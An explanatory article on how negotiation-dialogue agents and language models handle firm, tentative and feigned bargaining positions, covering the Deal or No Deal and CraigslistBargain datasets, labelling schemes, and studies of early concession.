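# How negotiation-dialogue agents handle firm and tentative positions

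## Bargaining terms and the two founding tasks

A negotiation-dialogue agent is a computer program that bargains in ordinary language, with a person or another program, over something like the price of a used bicycle. Since 2017, researchers have used transcripts of people haggling to train neural networks for this. More recently, they have also taken general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots such as Claude, given them a role and a price limit, and had them negotiate. The agent normally acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and the party it bargains with is its counterpart.

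People who bargain have some demands they will never drop and many they would trade for something better, and they occasionally pretend to want things they do not care about. Agents often handle these differences badly by conceding too early, refusing to concede at all, or accepting terms worse than no deal. Describing these failures requires a few terms, mostly from economics.

### A bookcase for 80 dollars

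Suppose Ana lists a bookcase for 80 dollars. A second-hand shop has already offered her 50, so she has no reason to take less from anyone else. Her walk-away point, meaning the worst terms a negotiator should accept rather than make no deal, is therefore 50 dollars. When the terms are a price, economists call this the reservation price. Tom, who wants the bookcase, can buy the same model elsewhere for 65, so his reservation price is 65, the most he should pay Ana. Neither of them knows the other's reservation price.

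An outside alternative gives an agent a reason to hold to its limit, which would otherwise be only a number in its instructions. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as bargainers, gives each agent a reservation price in its prompt and assures the agent that it can always trade with the market at that price if the talks fail.

The prices from 50 to 65 make up the zone of possible agreement, the range in which a deal benefits both sides. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses *s* for the seller's reservation price and *b* for the buyer's. In a deal at price *p*, the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. The two gains always add up to *b* − *s*, here 15 dollars, so the price only determines how the two sides split it. At 55 dollars, Ana gains 5 dollars and Tom gains 10, two thirds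 of the total.

Ana hopes to get 75 dollars, and Tom hopes to pay 45. These are target prices, not limits. Tom can pay 60, which is 15 dollars above his target, and still be 5 dollars better off than if he bought elsewhere.

Now the limits are reversed. The shop has offered Ana $65, and Tom can find the bookcase elsewhere for $50. At $57, Ana would lose $8 compared with selling to the shop, and Tom would lose $7. At $70, Ana would do well, but Tom would overpay by $20. No price works for both, so the right outcome in this no-gains case is no deal. In the formal model of Bergemann and colleagues, a party that breaks its own limit scores minus infinity, which means it should never do so. Ana and Tom cannot tell which of the two cases they are in, because the listing, the opening offers and the small talk may be identical in both.

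Premature concession is the mistake of giving ground, or accepting, before the other side's behaviour or the remaining time justifies it, as when Ana drops from 80 to 55 as soon as Tom remarks that the price seems high. Insistence is the mistake of repeating the same demand turn after turn, as when Ana answers every offer with "80". Insistence is different from firmness, though the two are easy to confuse. In the original case Ana would gladly take 60, so her 80 is not a firm position, however often she repeats it.

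### "I can't go below 50"

A firm position is a demand or limit that a negotiator will not give up for any offer the other side could make in this negotiation. For example, Ana can get 50 dollars at the shop, so she is stating a firm position when she tells Tom "I can't go below 50".

Ben is selling a similar bookcase and uses the same words. His real limit is 42. He would like 50 but would take 45 from a buyer who collects it today. His 50 is a tentative position, which is a demand or offer that its holder is ready to change in exchange for something or under pressure.

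Cleo also uses the same words. She is moving house and would accept 20. She does not care about getting 50, and names it so that a later drop to 40 will look like a sacrifice. Her 50 is a bluff, or a feigned position. A feigned position is a demand that someone pretends to care about, usually so that giving it up looks like a concession.

The three sellers differ in their hidden limits, which are 50, 42 and 20, but not in any way that their wording reveals. Tom can test a stated limit by offering 40 in cash, though a refusal wouldn't prove that the limit is real. If Cleo accepts, he learns that 50 was never her limit. If she refuses, he learns little, because Ana and Ben would refuse too.

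The professional rules for American lawyers reflect this ambiguity. Model Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association (ABA) forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment on the rule, quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, adds that by convention a party's intentions as to an acceptable settlement ordinarily do not count as such a statement. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* reports a similar ethics opinion, under which remarks that present a bargaining position without disclosing the client's bottom line are "posturing" or "puffing", and the other side would not ordinarily be justified in relying on them. An agent that takes every stated limit at face value is therefore more trusting than a lawyer would be, though it still has to recognize firm limits like Ana's.

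### Deal or No Deal

Feigned positions are easier to see when there are several things to divide, as in the older of the field's two founding tasks. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of people to split a small pool of books, hats and balls, five to seven items in all, by typing messages to each other. Each player saw a private value for each type of item. The values were set so that the whole pool was worth 10 points to each player, every item was worth something to at least one of them, and some items were worth something to both. The two players could therefore never both score 10.

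One of their scenarios has three books, three hats and a ball. One player values each book at 2 points, and each hat and the ball at 1. The other values each hat at 2, and each book and the ball at 1. If each player takes the three items they prefer, both get 6 points, plus 1 for whoever gets the ball. If the books and hats go the other way, each player gets only 3 points from them. The players have to find the better division by talking. Facebook's own description of the work, *Deal or no deal*, explains that a player who says they want the ball can be inferred to value it highly. A feigned position exploits that inference. A player who values hats at 5 each and books at nothing can open by asking for the books, and later give them up as though this were a concession.

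When one player marked the deal as agreed, both separately entered the division they thought they had settled on. If the entries conflicted, both scored zero. After 10 turns, they could also finish with no agreement, again for zero points. No item has a negative value, so the walk-away point is zero for everyone and any deal worth a single point beats no deal. No-gains cases therefore cannot arise. A player who only counts points and says "I need both hats" is hardly ever stating a firm position in the strict sense, since one hat would still be better than nothing.

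Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They paid workers 15 cents a dialogue, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and under eight words a turn, and about 80 per cent ended in agreement. People still got quite heated. Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, show an exchange in which one player makes a "final offer" of four books, the other demands an even split or nothing, and both threaten to walk away. They then agree on a deal after one offers to take a hat and a book. With only a 5-cent bonus at stake, the word "final" may not have signalled a firm position.

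### CraigslistBargain

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) observed that most utterances in games like Deal or No Deal are direct offers, whereas real bargaining involves more questions and persuasion. So the team built a more realistic task from 1,402 Craigslist classified ads in the San Francisco Bay Area for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Mechanical Turk workers played buyer and seller and produced 6,682 dialogues, averaging 9.2 turns and about twice as many words per turn as in Deal or No Deal. The instructions encouraged them to embellish the item and make side offers such as free delivery.

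Both players see the listing price. The buyer also receives a private target, which He and colleagues set at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 of the listing price, so each listing yields three scenarios. In the sample dialogues on Hugging Face's *craigslist_bargains* dataset page, however, the targets are about 0.6, 0.76 and 0.92 of the listing price, so anyone working with the files should read the recorded target rather than compute it. Neither player receives a reservation price, which makes it harder to label firmness afterwards. Either player may quit at any time, which ends the task without a deal.

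In one dialogue, a ten-year-old television is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer suggests $150. The seller says that is a little too low and proposes $245 with free delivery. The buyer counters with $225, delivery included, and the seller agrees. The buyer seems content with the deal, although the price is $33 above the target.

That dialogue ends with a binding offer, which becomes the deal if the other side accepts it. After the friendly "deal" in the chat, the seller enters a formal offer of 225, and there is no deal until the buyer accepts it. A price mentioned in talk is not binding in this way. In free conversation the two are often hard to tell apart because, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, a mentioned price may be an offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. Their agents, which bargain over the same 1,402 listings and some goods from Amazon,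 use one command for offers and another for messages.

He and colleagues also translated each utterance into a dialogue act, a short code for what the utterance does. When the buyer opens by complaining about the television's age and then asks "How about 150?", the code is propose(price=150), which keeps the number but not how the buyer said it.

People in these dialogues can state their limits emphatically, but they don't always keep to them. In the Hugging Face samples, a bicycle seller says "I'm not going under 700", and the buyer promptly agrees to 700. A rug seller needs "at least 400" but asks for 395 a turn later. A car buyer says 7,200 is the most they can manage, then pays 7,350. A second copy of the data, Hugging Face's *craigslist bargains*, includes a landlord who calls 2,700 a final offer, repeats it, and lets a prospective tenant go who could spend 2,000 at most. The landlord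 comes nearest to showing a firm position, but nobody tested it with an offer just below the limit, such as 2,600.

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Imitation training, also called supervised learning or supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to predict what the negotiators in a set of example dialogues said. Lewis and colleagues turned each conversation into two training examples, one from each player's side. An example begins with the player's private situation *g*, six numbers giving the count of each item type and what one item of that type is worth to the player. The dialogue follows, with markers for who wrote what. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each word in the dialogue, given *g* and all the words before it. In symbols, it minimises −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁…*x*ₜ₋₁, *g*), where *x*ₜ is the word at position *t*, along with a similar term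 for predicting the final division of the items. The formula does not include the player's final score, so if a worker gave in for no good reason, the model learns to predict that too.

Reward training is reinforcement learning in which the model is scored on the deal it obtains. Lewis and colleagues started from the imitation-trained model and had it negotiate with a fixed copy of itself. After each dialogue they subtracted the running average μ of earlier scores from the model's score *r*, then made the model's words more likely if the difference was positive and less likely if it was negative. Each word's weight in the update is this difference multiplied by 0.95 for every position between the word and the end of the dialogue. If the average is 5 points, a deal worth 8 gives the last word a weight of +3 and a word ten positions earlier about +1.8. After every four reward updates they made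 one ordinary imitation update to keep the language recognisably human.

The agent's behavior then depends on how deals are scored. For CraigslistBargain, He and colleagues tried a score that gives the buyer 1 at the buyer's target, the seller 1 at the listing price, and both 0 halfway between, with −1 for each if there is no agreement. For the television, a price of 225 dollars scores about 0.2 for the buyer and −0.2 for the seller. A sale at 192 would give the seller −1, the same as no sale. Under this rule, the seller's walk-away point is therefore 192, which is the buyer's secret target and is unrelated to what the television is worth to its owner. Researchers still combine the two methods. Bergemann and colleagues, for example, trained current open-weight models first by imitation and then by reward.

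### When a "no" is final

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents bargained over real goods. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agents first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and for how much, then haggled with one another and closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. They closed these deals without asking anyone for final approval, which Anthropic does not recommend for real use.

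If its principal has said "not below 50", an agent in that position must keep refusing 45, even after ten rounds of friendly pressure, and leave without a deal if the counterpart offers no more. If the counterpart says "not below 50", the agent has to work out whether it is dealing with Ana, Ben or Cleo. It may mistake Ana's limit for a bluff, keep pressing her, and lose a deal at 50 that its principal would have welcomed. Or it may believe Cleo's bluff, and its principal then pays 50 dollars for a bookcase that was available for 20.

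## Labelling firmness in negotiation data

To teach an agent to tell Ana from Cleo, a developer needs transcripts in which each stated limit is labelled as real or not. Neither Deal or No Deal nor CraigslistBargain has these labels, partly because nobody has added them, which annotators could still do. The bigger problem is that most of the people in these conversations never had a real limit.

### Limits that nobody recorded

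Since the walk-away point in Deal or No Deal is always zero, its data is more useful for studying feigned positions than firm ones. Lewis and colleagues recorded what every item was worth to each player, so researchers can search for players who demanded something worthless to them and later gave it up. These are only possible cases of feigning, because some players may have opened by asking for everything. There may also be few of them, since Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as generally honest.

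In the CraigslistBargain rows that Hugging Face displays, the "Bottomline" field, whose name suggests the missing limit, is "None" for both buyer and seller. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains* describes the field only as "TBD". The "Target" field does have numbers, but a target is not a limit, and the seller's target is just the listing price.

He and colleagues still needed limits, because their agents measure prices on a scale from 0 at the bottom line to 1 at the target. They assumed that the buyer's bottom line was the listing price and the seller's was 70% of it. For the $275 television, the buyer will pay up to $275 and the seller will go down to $192.50. The agreed price of $225 then scores about 0.60 for the buyer and 0.39 for the seller.

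Under these assumptions the buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so a deal that benefits both sides is always possible. The assumed limits also don't always match what people did. In one of the Hugging Face samples, a landlord advertises a house at $2,599 a month, asks for $2,000, and then says "ok" to $1,500. The landlord's assumed limit would be about $1,819. It seems more likely that the landlord never had such a limit than that they broke it.

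Bergemann and colleagues reused the same listings but assigned reservation prices differently. They treat half the posted price as the item's historical low and draw the seller's reservation price at random from between 0.6 and 0.9 of that low. The buyer's can fall anywhere from 0.4 of the low to slightly above the posted price. About 35 per cent of the resulting scenarios are no-gains cases. For the television, the seller's limit would be between $82.50 and $123.75, far below the $192.50 that He and colleagues assumed. The two approaches don't really conflict, because Bergemann and colleagues are writing instructions for new agents, which receive their limits before they start bargaining. Nobody can apply these limits to the 2018 transcripts, because the people who typed those conversations never saw them.

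Even the word "firm" can be misleading in this dataset. One ad, for a $65 wireless access point, opens with "Price is firm." When a buyer offers $25, the seller answers that they can work out a deal and suggests $60. The ad and the reply conflict because the original owner wrote the ad on Craigslist, while a Mechanical Turk worker played the seller. A model trained on this exchange might learn to treat a "firm" price as open to a discount of about 8 per cent.

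### What the dialogue-act parser keeps

CraigslistBargain does come with one set of labels, the dialogue acts. He and colleagues produced them with a parser, a program that first looks for prices and for phrases such as "go lower". A number counts as a price if it has a dollar sign. Without one, it counts if the words next to it are ones that appear next to prices in the training data and it is no more than 1.5 times the listing price. The parser then goes through an ordered list of rules and outputs the first code that matches, or "unknown" if none does. These are the codes that matter most for firmness:

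| Code | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| propose | The first mention of a price |
| counter | A new price |
| insist | The same offer as the previous one |
| vague-price | No price, but a phrase such as "come down", "lowest" or "too high" |
| agree | "Ok", "deal", "that works" and similar, with no word of disagreement |
| disagree | "No", "not", "n't", "nothing" or "dont" |

In one of the team's test chats, a bot tries to buy a Fitbit listed at $60. It keeps offering $36, and the human seller eventually answers, "I am not going lower than $50".

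The parser finds the price, $50. It is not the first price, since 60 and 36 have already come up, so propose does not apply. Insist does not apply either, because 50 is a different number, and the vague-price rule applies only when there is no price. The sentence could still be counter, because 50 is new, or disagree, because it contains "not". He and colleagues do not state which of these two the parser checks first, but they code one of the television seller's turns, which also contains "not" and a new price, as counter(245). The Fitbit seller's sentence therefore most likely becomes counter(50).

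A seller who announces a limit of $50 and one who asks "How about $50?" would both get the code counter(50), which omits the words that distinguish the limit from the suggestion. If disagree came first, the code would omit the number too.

Similarly, "Please come down a bit" and "That is my lowest" name no price and both match vague-price, although the first asks for a concession and the second refuses one.

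If the Fitbit seller now repeats the 50, the code changes to insist(50). Ana and Cleo would both get this code, though Ana would be repeating her real limit and Cleo an invented one. The code records only that a number was repeated, and even that may be unreliable. Earlier in the chat, the seller answers a request for 36 with "no I cannot accept $36". This refusal could be coded as insist(36), because the price matches the previous offer and the published rule doesn't specify whose offer counts.

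He and colleagues say they meant the codes to capture only a rough outline of each move. The component that writes the agent's sentences still has access to the full conversation. But the component that chooses the agent's next move uses only the codes and the scenario description, so it receives the same input whether the seller said "not going lower than" or "how about".

The 838 test dialogues have no codes, according to Hugging Face. The example record there uses the name "init-price", apparently for what the paper calls "propose".

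### Separating offers from talk

The parser also treats every price it finds as an offer, although a price in free text may not be one. Bergemann and colleagues call this ambiguity the measurement problem.

CraigslistBargain contains many prices that are not firm offers from the speaker. The seller of a 2004 Lexus, who is asking $7,500, points out that Blue Book, a guide to used-car values, lists the car at $8,500. Because this is a new price with a dollar sign, the published rules could label the turn counter(8500), which would wrongly record the seller as asking for $1,000 more. A buyer promises to pay 700 for a bicycle if it looks good in person, which is only a conditional offer. The seller of another bicycle says somebody else has offered $160, which may not be true.

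Bergemann and colleagues solve this by taking offers out of the conversation. Their agents act through tool calls, which are typed commands that the simulator carries out:

- make_offer submits a price, with an optional extra such as free delivery.
- respond_to_offer accepts or rejects the other side's offer.
- send_message carries everything the agent wants to say.
- quit_negotiation ends the talks without a deal.

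Two more commands look up market prices and wait for the counterpart. With this system, the Blue Book figure would go into a message, and no program would count it as a bid. Researchers can then calculate who conceded what without reading the conversations, which matters when there are 15,000, as in the team's tournament between models.

make_offer has no way to mark an offer as final. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each offer 50, the log will contain three identical entries. An agent can say "This is my final offer" only in a message, which is free text. Rejections don't include reasons either. Quitting is stronger evidence of firmness, because the agent gives up any deal still available, but an agent can also quit too early. A "final" field would be easy to add, but it would record only the agent's claim, which may be false.

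This environment does include each agent's true limit, since the researchers assign the reservation prices. They use it to calculate a concession rate, which for a seller is the drop from one offer to the next divided by the distance between the earlier offer and the limit. If Ana goes from 80 to 70 with a limit of 50, she gives up a third of her remaining room. Ben, whose limit is 42, gives up only 26 per cent with the same move. The two concessions would look the same in a CraigslistBargain transcript.

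### Label sets that come closer

Not all other datasets and coding schemes are useful for studying firmness. STAC, for example, contains chats between people playing the board game Settlers of Catan, in which they trade goods such as wood and sheep. Its messages average 4.2 tokens, or roughly four words, according to He and colleagues, which leaves little room to state a limit and even less to hedge one.

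*FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a more promising scheme, used by an agent that bargains for sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese flea-market platform. The agent chooses among seven actions. One, REJECT, means there is no room for negotiation and the agent should stick to its bottom price. Another, COUNTER-NOPRICE, asks for a different price without naming one. The 2018 parser misses this distinction because "That is my lowest" and "That's too low" both match its vague-price rule.

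But these actions are the agent's own moves. Kong and colleagues deliberately leave out the buyer's strategies, and the agent's price extractor extracts only a number from what the buyer writes, so there is no label for a buyer's "that's all I have on me". The agent also picks its style of persuasion at random from a list of seven, one of which stresses the item's cost, quality or bottom price, so it may mention a bottom price when it could still go much lower. Its transcripts would therefore be poor material for teaching another model to recognize firmness.

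Two codebooks from 2026 try to separate firmness from pressure. One is in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), which had pairs of language models divide up shared resources and used other models to label each round. One label covers threatening language, such as "leave me the stone or I'll take all of it". The instructions exclude "firm but non-coercive preference statements" and ordinary refusals. The model's labels agreed well with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but this result rests on very few cases, because the human found threats in only two of the 40 rounds that both labelled.

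A second label, agreement abandonment, compares an agent's public commitment with what it finally does. This helps in studying firmness because the labeller must look at words and conduct separately. But Yao and colleagues define commitment broadly. They count "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as a commitment but not "I might take wood", although most people would hear both as tentative.

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, go further in separating bids from the attitudes expressed with them. Their two agents bargain over how to divide a road between self-driving cars and human drivers. For each turn, one code records whether the agent raised, lowered or held its bid. Another records its attitude as one of six options, including Threat and Push, which means trying to make the other side change its position. Firmness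 alone does not count as Push. "I will hold my bid to show that I will not concede" would count only if its stated aim were to pressure the opponent into conceding.

The agents in this study also write a private note and a private bid before each public message. Only 44.5 per cent of turns had the same attitude label in private and in public, even though the two bids were often identical. This suggests that the tone of a message is a weak guide to the position behind it, though the same model, Gemma3-12B, did both the bargaining and the labelling. Zhou and colleagues define the private bid as the agent's current target, which it may change every round, so the bid is not a limit.

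This game has a real walk-away point, although the codebook has no label for it. If the agents fail to agree within five rounds, each side gets a share of the road in proportion to its traffic, and each round of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 10 per cent. A side that would get a third of the road this way should accept anything above about 22 per cent in the first round, but nothing below a third in the last. So a labeller could work out the limit for each turn and compare it with what the agent says.

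Neither codebook has a label for claiming a limit. In Hugging Face's second copy of CraigslistBargain, someone selling office cubicles tells a buyer who has offered 235 that it is "either 360 or nothing". Yao and colleagues include ultimatums under threatening language, so a labeller might well tag this as a threat. Zhou and colleagues count a mention that the talks may fail as a threat only if the speaker uses it as leverage. Whether or not labellers tag the line as a threat, the labels would not show that the seller named 360 as the limit.

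### A procedure with three fields

A better approach is to stop looking for a single label. When someone states a limit, the labeller can fill in three separate fields:

1. **Stated firmness.** Record what the speaker claims, including the number and any hedge, and note whether each price is an offer, a hypothetical or a market reference. The labeller should not read past this turn, because knowing how the negotiation ended will colour how the words sound. Zhou and colleagues apply the same restriction to their attitude labels.
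2. **Later behaviour.** Read the rest of the conversation and record whether the speaker went past the stated limit, held to it when the other side pressed for more, or never had to defend it.
3. **True limit.** Copy this from the instructions that the negotiator received. If there were none, write "unknown". Don't work it out from the other two fields.

In the Lexus negotiation, for example, the buyer offers 7,200 and the seller asks to meet in the middle. The buyer refuses, saying "i think 7200 is as high as I can go". The seller says they can't go that low and cites Blue Book. After a question about the mileage, the buyer offers 7,350 and the seller accepts.

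| Statement | Stated firmness | Later behaviour | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer: 7,200 is as high as I can go | Claims a limit of 7,200, hedged with "i think" | Went past it by 150 | Unknown |
| Seller: I can't go that low | Claims a limit above 7,200, without naming it | Never had to defend it, because the buyer's next offer was higher | Unknown |

The buyer first refused to meet in the middle, but the final price is exactly halfway between 7,200 and 7,500, so the 7,200 was not a firm position. The transcript doesn't show whether it was tentative or feigned, because that depends on what the buyer privately cared about.

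Neither available figure belongs in the last column. The file gives the buyer a target of 6,900, but the buyer's first offer was already higher, so the target wasn't a limit. The bottom line that He and colleagues assume for the seller would be 5,250, but the seller never saw that number. Anyone who entered it would have to conclude that the seller was bluffing by almost 2,000 dollars.

The three fields also show that existing transcripts can supply many confirmed examples of limits that were not firm, but hardly any of limits that were. In the second Hugging Face copy, a sofa seller says that 90 is the lowest they will go and then takes 75, so the 90 was not firm. But the landlord who held out for 2,700 and let the tenant leave may have had a real limit, or may just have misjudged the tenant. To get confirmed examples of firm limits, researchers have to give negotiators their limits before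 the conversation starts and record them.

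## Early concession in imitation-trained agents and language models

Most people in the 2017 and 2018 transcripts had no real limit to defend, and many conceded when pressed. In both founding studies, the agents trained to imitate them conceded more often than they did, although imitation should have produced about the same rate.

### The first imitation-trained agents

Lewis and colleagues describe their imitation-trained model as "overly willing to compromise". They tested it against Mechanical Turk workers, who thought they were playing another person. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the model averaged 4.7 points out of 10 and the workers 5.8. In the dialogues that ended in a deal, the gap was wider, at 6.2 to 7.6. The conversations averaged 5.3 turns, compared with 6.6 when two people played each other.

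Despite this willingness, the model and its human partners agreed in 76.5 per cent of dialogues, slightly less often than pairs of people. Two copies of the model agreed more often, in 87.9 per cent of dialogues, but in about half of their deals at least one copy could have scored more without lowering the other's score. That was true of less than a quarter of the deals between people.

He et al. got a similar result on CraigslistBargain with a model that learned to imitate the dialogues word by word. On their scale, where 0 is the midpoint between the two targets, the model averaged −0.32 against human partners, while people averaged −0.07. For a buyer of the $275 television with a target of $192, the model's score means paying about $247, and the human score about $236. The model's dialogues were shorter than those between people (7.8 turns against 10.2), and fewer ended in a deal (75 per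 cent against 91).

In one published chat, the model is buying a Fitbit listed at $60. The seller offers to deliver it for the full $60, and the model counters with $52. The seller repeats the offer and asks "Deal?" The model accepts with "yes, i can do that", agreeing to pay $8 more even though the seller has neither lowered the price nor given a new reason. Under the study's scoring rule, a buyer who pays the listing price gets −1, the same as for no deal, so refusing once more could not have lowered the model's score.

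He et al. also ran a word-level model on Deal or No Deal. One game has two books worth 4 points each to the model, a hat worth 2, and two balls worth nothing. The model asks for the books and the hat, which would give it all 10 points. The worker offers one book and one ball, saying "i need a hat and a book". The model concedes at once, saying "ok", and ends up with 4 points. The hat was worth nothing to the worker, so the demand for it was probably feigned.

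### Why agreement is a likely reply

These models concede early partly because of how they generate replies. Lewis and colleagues point out that accepting an offer often has a higher likelihood under the model than making a counteroffer, because there are fewer ways to agree. A person can agree by typing "deal" or "ok", but a counteroffer has to specify items or a price, and perhaps a reason, so any particular counteroffer is rare even if counteroffers as a group are common.

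Suppose that at some point in a negotiation, people accept 30 per cent of the time, always by typing "deal". Otherwise they make one of 14 different counteroffers, each with a probability of 5 per cent. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly and sampled from them would say "deal" 30 per cent of the time, as people do, but if it always chose the most likely sentence, it would say "deal" every time.

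Lewis and colleagues used a setting between these two. They doubled the model's logits, the raw scores that it exponentiates to get probabilities. This has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. Doubling the logits makes the output less erratic because it favours words that were already likely.

In the example, squaring reduces "deal" from 0.30 to 0.09 and each of the 14 counteroffers from 0.05 to 0.0025, for a counteroffer total of 0.035. The probability of "deal" is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.035) = 0.72. The model accepts 72 per cent of the time, although the people it imitates accept only 30 per cent.

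In practice, sampling works word by word rather than sentence by sentence, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. When several counteroffers start with the same words, such as "how about", their probabilities add up at those words, which weakens the effect and could sometimes cancel it.

Lewis and colleagues also left the imitation-trained model unchanged and altered only how it chose replies. It drafted ten candidate replies, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average score. Against people, its average score rose from 4.7 to 5.2, while its partners' fell from 5.8 to 5.4. At least some of the model's tendency to concede therefore came from how it chose replies, not from what it had learned about negotiation.

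A second model from He and colleagues, which learned to imitate dialogue acts instead of words, also fits this account. All the ways of proposing $50 become one code, so varied wording no longer puts proposals at a disadvantage. This model averaged 0.06, better than people, and its dialogues ran to 14 turns. It bought the same Fitbit for $49 after opening at $36. The two models also differ in other ways, such as how they produce sentences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. He and colleagues attribute the word-level model's quick deals to how common phrases like "deal" and "I can do that" are in negotiation dialogues.

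### Five language models, 15,000 negotiations

Developers train today's language models on far more than haggling, then train them further to follow instructions. To see how such models bargain, Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament with five models from 2025: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, 200 of them no-gains cases, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

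The seller posted a price first, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. All the models received the same prompt, which advised them to open aggressively and make smaller concessions as the talks went on, so conceding quickly went against the prompt.

The figures below come from the 400 listings where a deal could benefit both sides. They show the average share of the available gain that each model captured when it made a deal. (The models almost never broke their own limits in these cases.)

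| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. In each round, it closed an average of 67% of the gap between its last offer and its limit, while o3 closed 47%. Suppose Tom opens at 35 dollars for Ana's bookcase, and his limit is 65. At Flash's rate, his next two offers are about 55 and 62. At o3's rate, they are about 49 and 57.

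Flash accordingly kept a smaller share of the gain than o3. With a zone of possible agreement from $50 to $65, Flash's 24.3 per cent share means paying about $61.35, while o3's share means paying about $57.90. Flash did worst on cheap items, keeping 17 per cent of the gain, compared with 30 per cent on the most expensive ones. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the wider zones on expensive items make up for a poor strategy.

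Although Flash conceded quickly as a buyer, it had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, 86.4 per cent, against 98.0 per cent for o3. The concession rates cover only negotiations that ended in a valid deal, so they don't describe the failures. Bergemann and colleagues link those failures to Flash walking away more often. Flash also had the shortest negotiations as a buyer, averaging 5.72 rounds. It seems to have conceded quickly in some negotiations and left others too early.

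As a seller, the same model did about as well as GPT-4.1 and closed 94.9 per cent of its deals. Among sellers, o3 conceded fastest, at 0.55 per round, yet captured the largest share.

o3's opening price explains this. It averaged 3.04 times o3's own limit, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. If Ana, whose limit is 50, opened like o3, she would ask for 152 and then drop to about 96. If she opened at 100 and conceded at Gemini 2.5 Pro's slower rate of 0.43, she would drop to about 78. A high concession rate alone therefore doesn't show that an agent conceded too early. A developer also needs to know the agent's opening price and what the other side was doing when the agent conceded.

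### Comparisons with people

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared four small OpenAI models with recorded human negotiations over a house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself 100 times.

Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), where *x* is the turn and *y* the offer. In this curve, *b* sets how far the offers move in total and *a* sets how suddenly they move. The fastest movement falls in a window about 1.32/|*a*| turns wide. Their Concession-Rigidity Index is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. The index is near 1 for a negotiator who holds still, moves in one short burst and holds still again, and near 0 for one who moves steadily throughout.

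People scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.008 as a buyer, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, slightly above the human score. In a five-turn negotiation, the window lasts about 1.4 turns at a score of 0.72 and nearly all five at a score of 0.008.

The prices suggest that the GPT-4.1-mini buyer was firm, although Shah and colleagues read its low score as a sign of over-compliance. It opened at around $225,000, and the median deal was also $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The supposedly rigid GPT-4o-mini seller also ended at $225,000, its own limit. The index is misleading here because it leaves out *b*. It measures when a negotiator moves but not how far, so a buyer that raises its offer by $100 can get the same score as one that raises it by $10,000.

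The early concessions in this study came mostly from the sellers. People settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the limits, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini sellers typically conceded the whole range between the limits. Several models also revealed their reservation price early when selling, against their instructions. The buyers may look tougher than they were. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print, which come from a follow-up experiment, set a target price of $225,000, so a buyer that opens at that price may just be following its prompt.

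That follow-up varied each side's time pressure and the quality of its alternatives. With the house details in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer had the stronger position. Even when the buyer had other houses to choose from and was in no hurry, it typically went up to its limit.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values of between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colours. The players took turns making a total of nine trade proposals and could not chat. People played only with people, and each model played only with copies of itself.

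With three colours of chip, groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62 per cent of the greatest possible gain and groups of people captured 59 per cent. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the models tended to offer more than they asked for, sometimes five for one. The models were also more likely than people to propose trades that would have left the proposer worse off.

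The group totals don't show this because when one player trades away a chip for too little, the player who receives it gains. Someone looking only at the totals could conclude that GPT-4o bargains like a person. Since the groups never mixed, the study doesn't show how much people would have taken from the models. It does suggest that early concession has causes besides wording, because players who only propose trades can't fall back on saying "deal".

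### Tests of newer models

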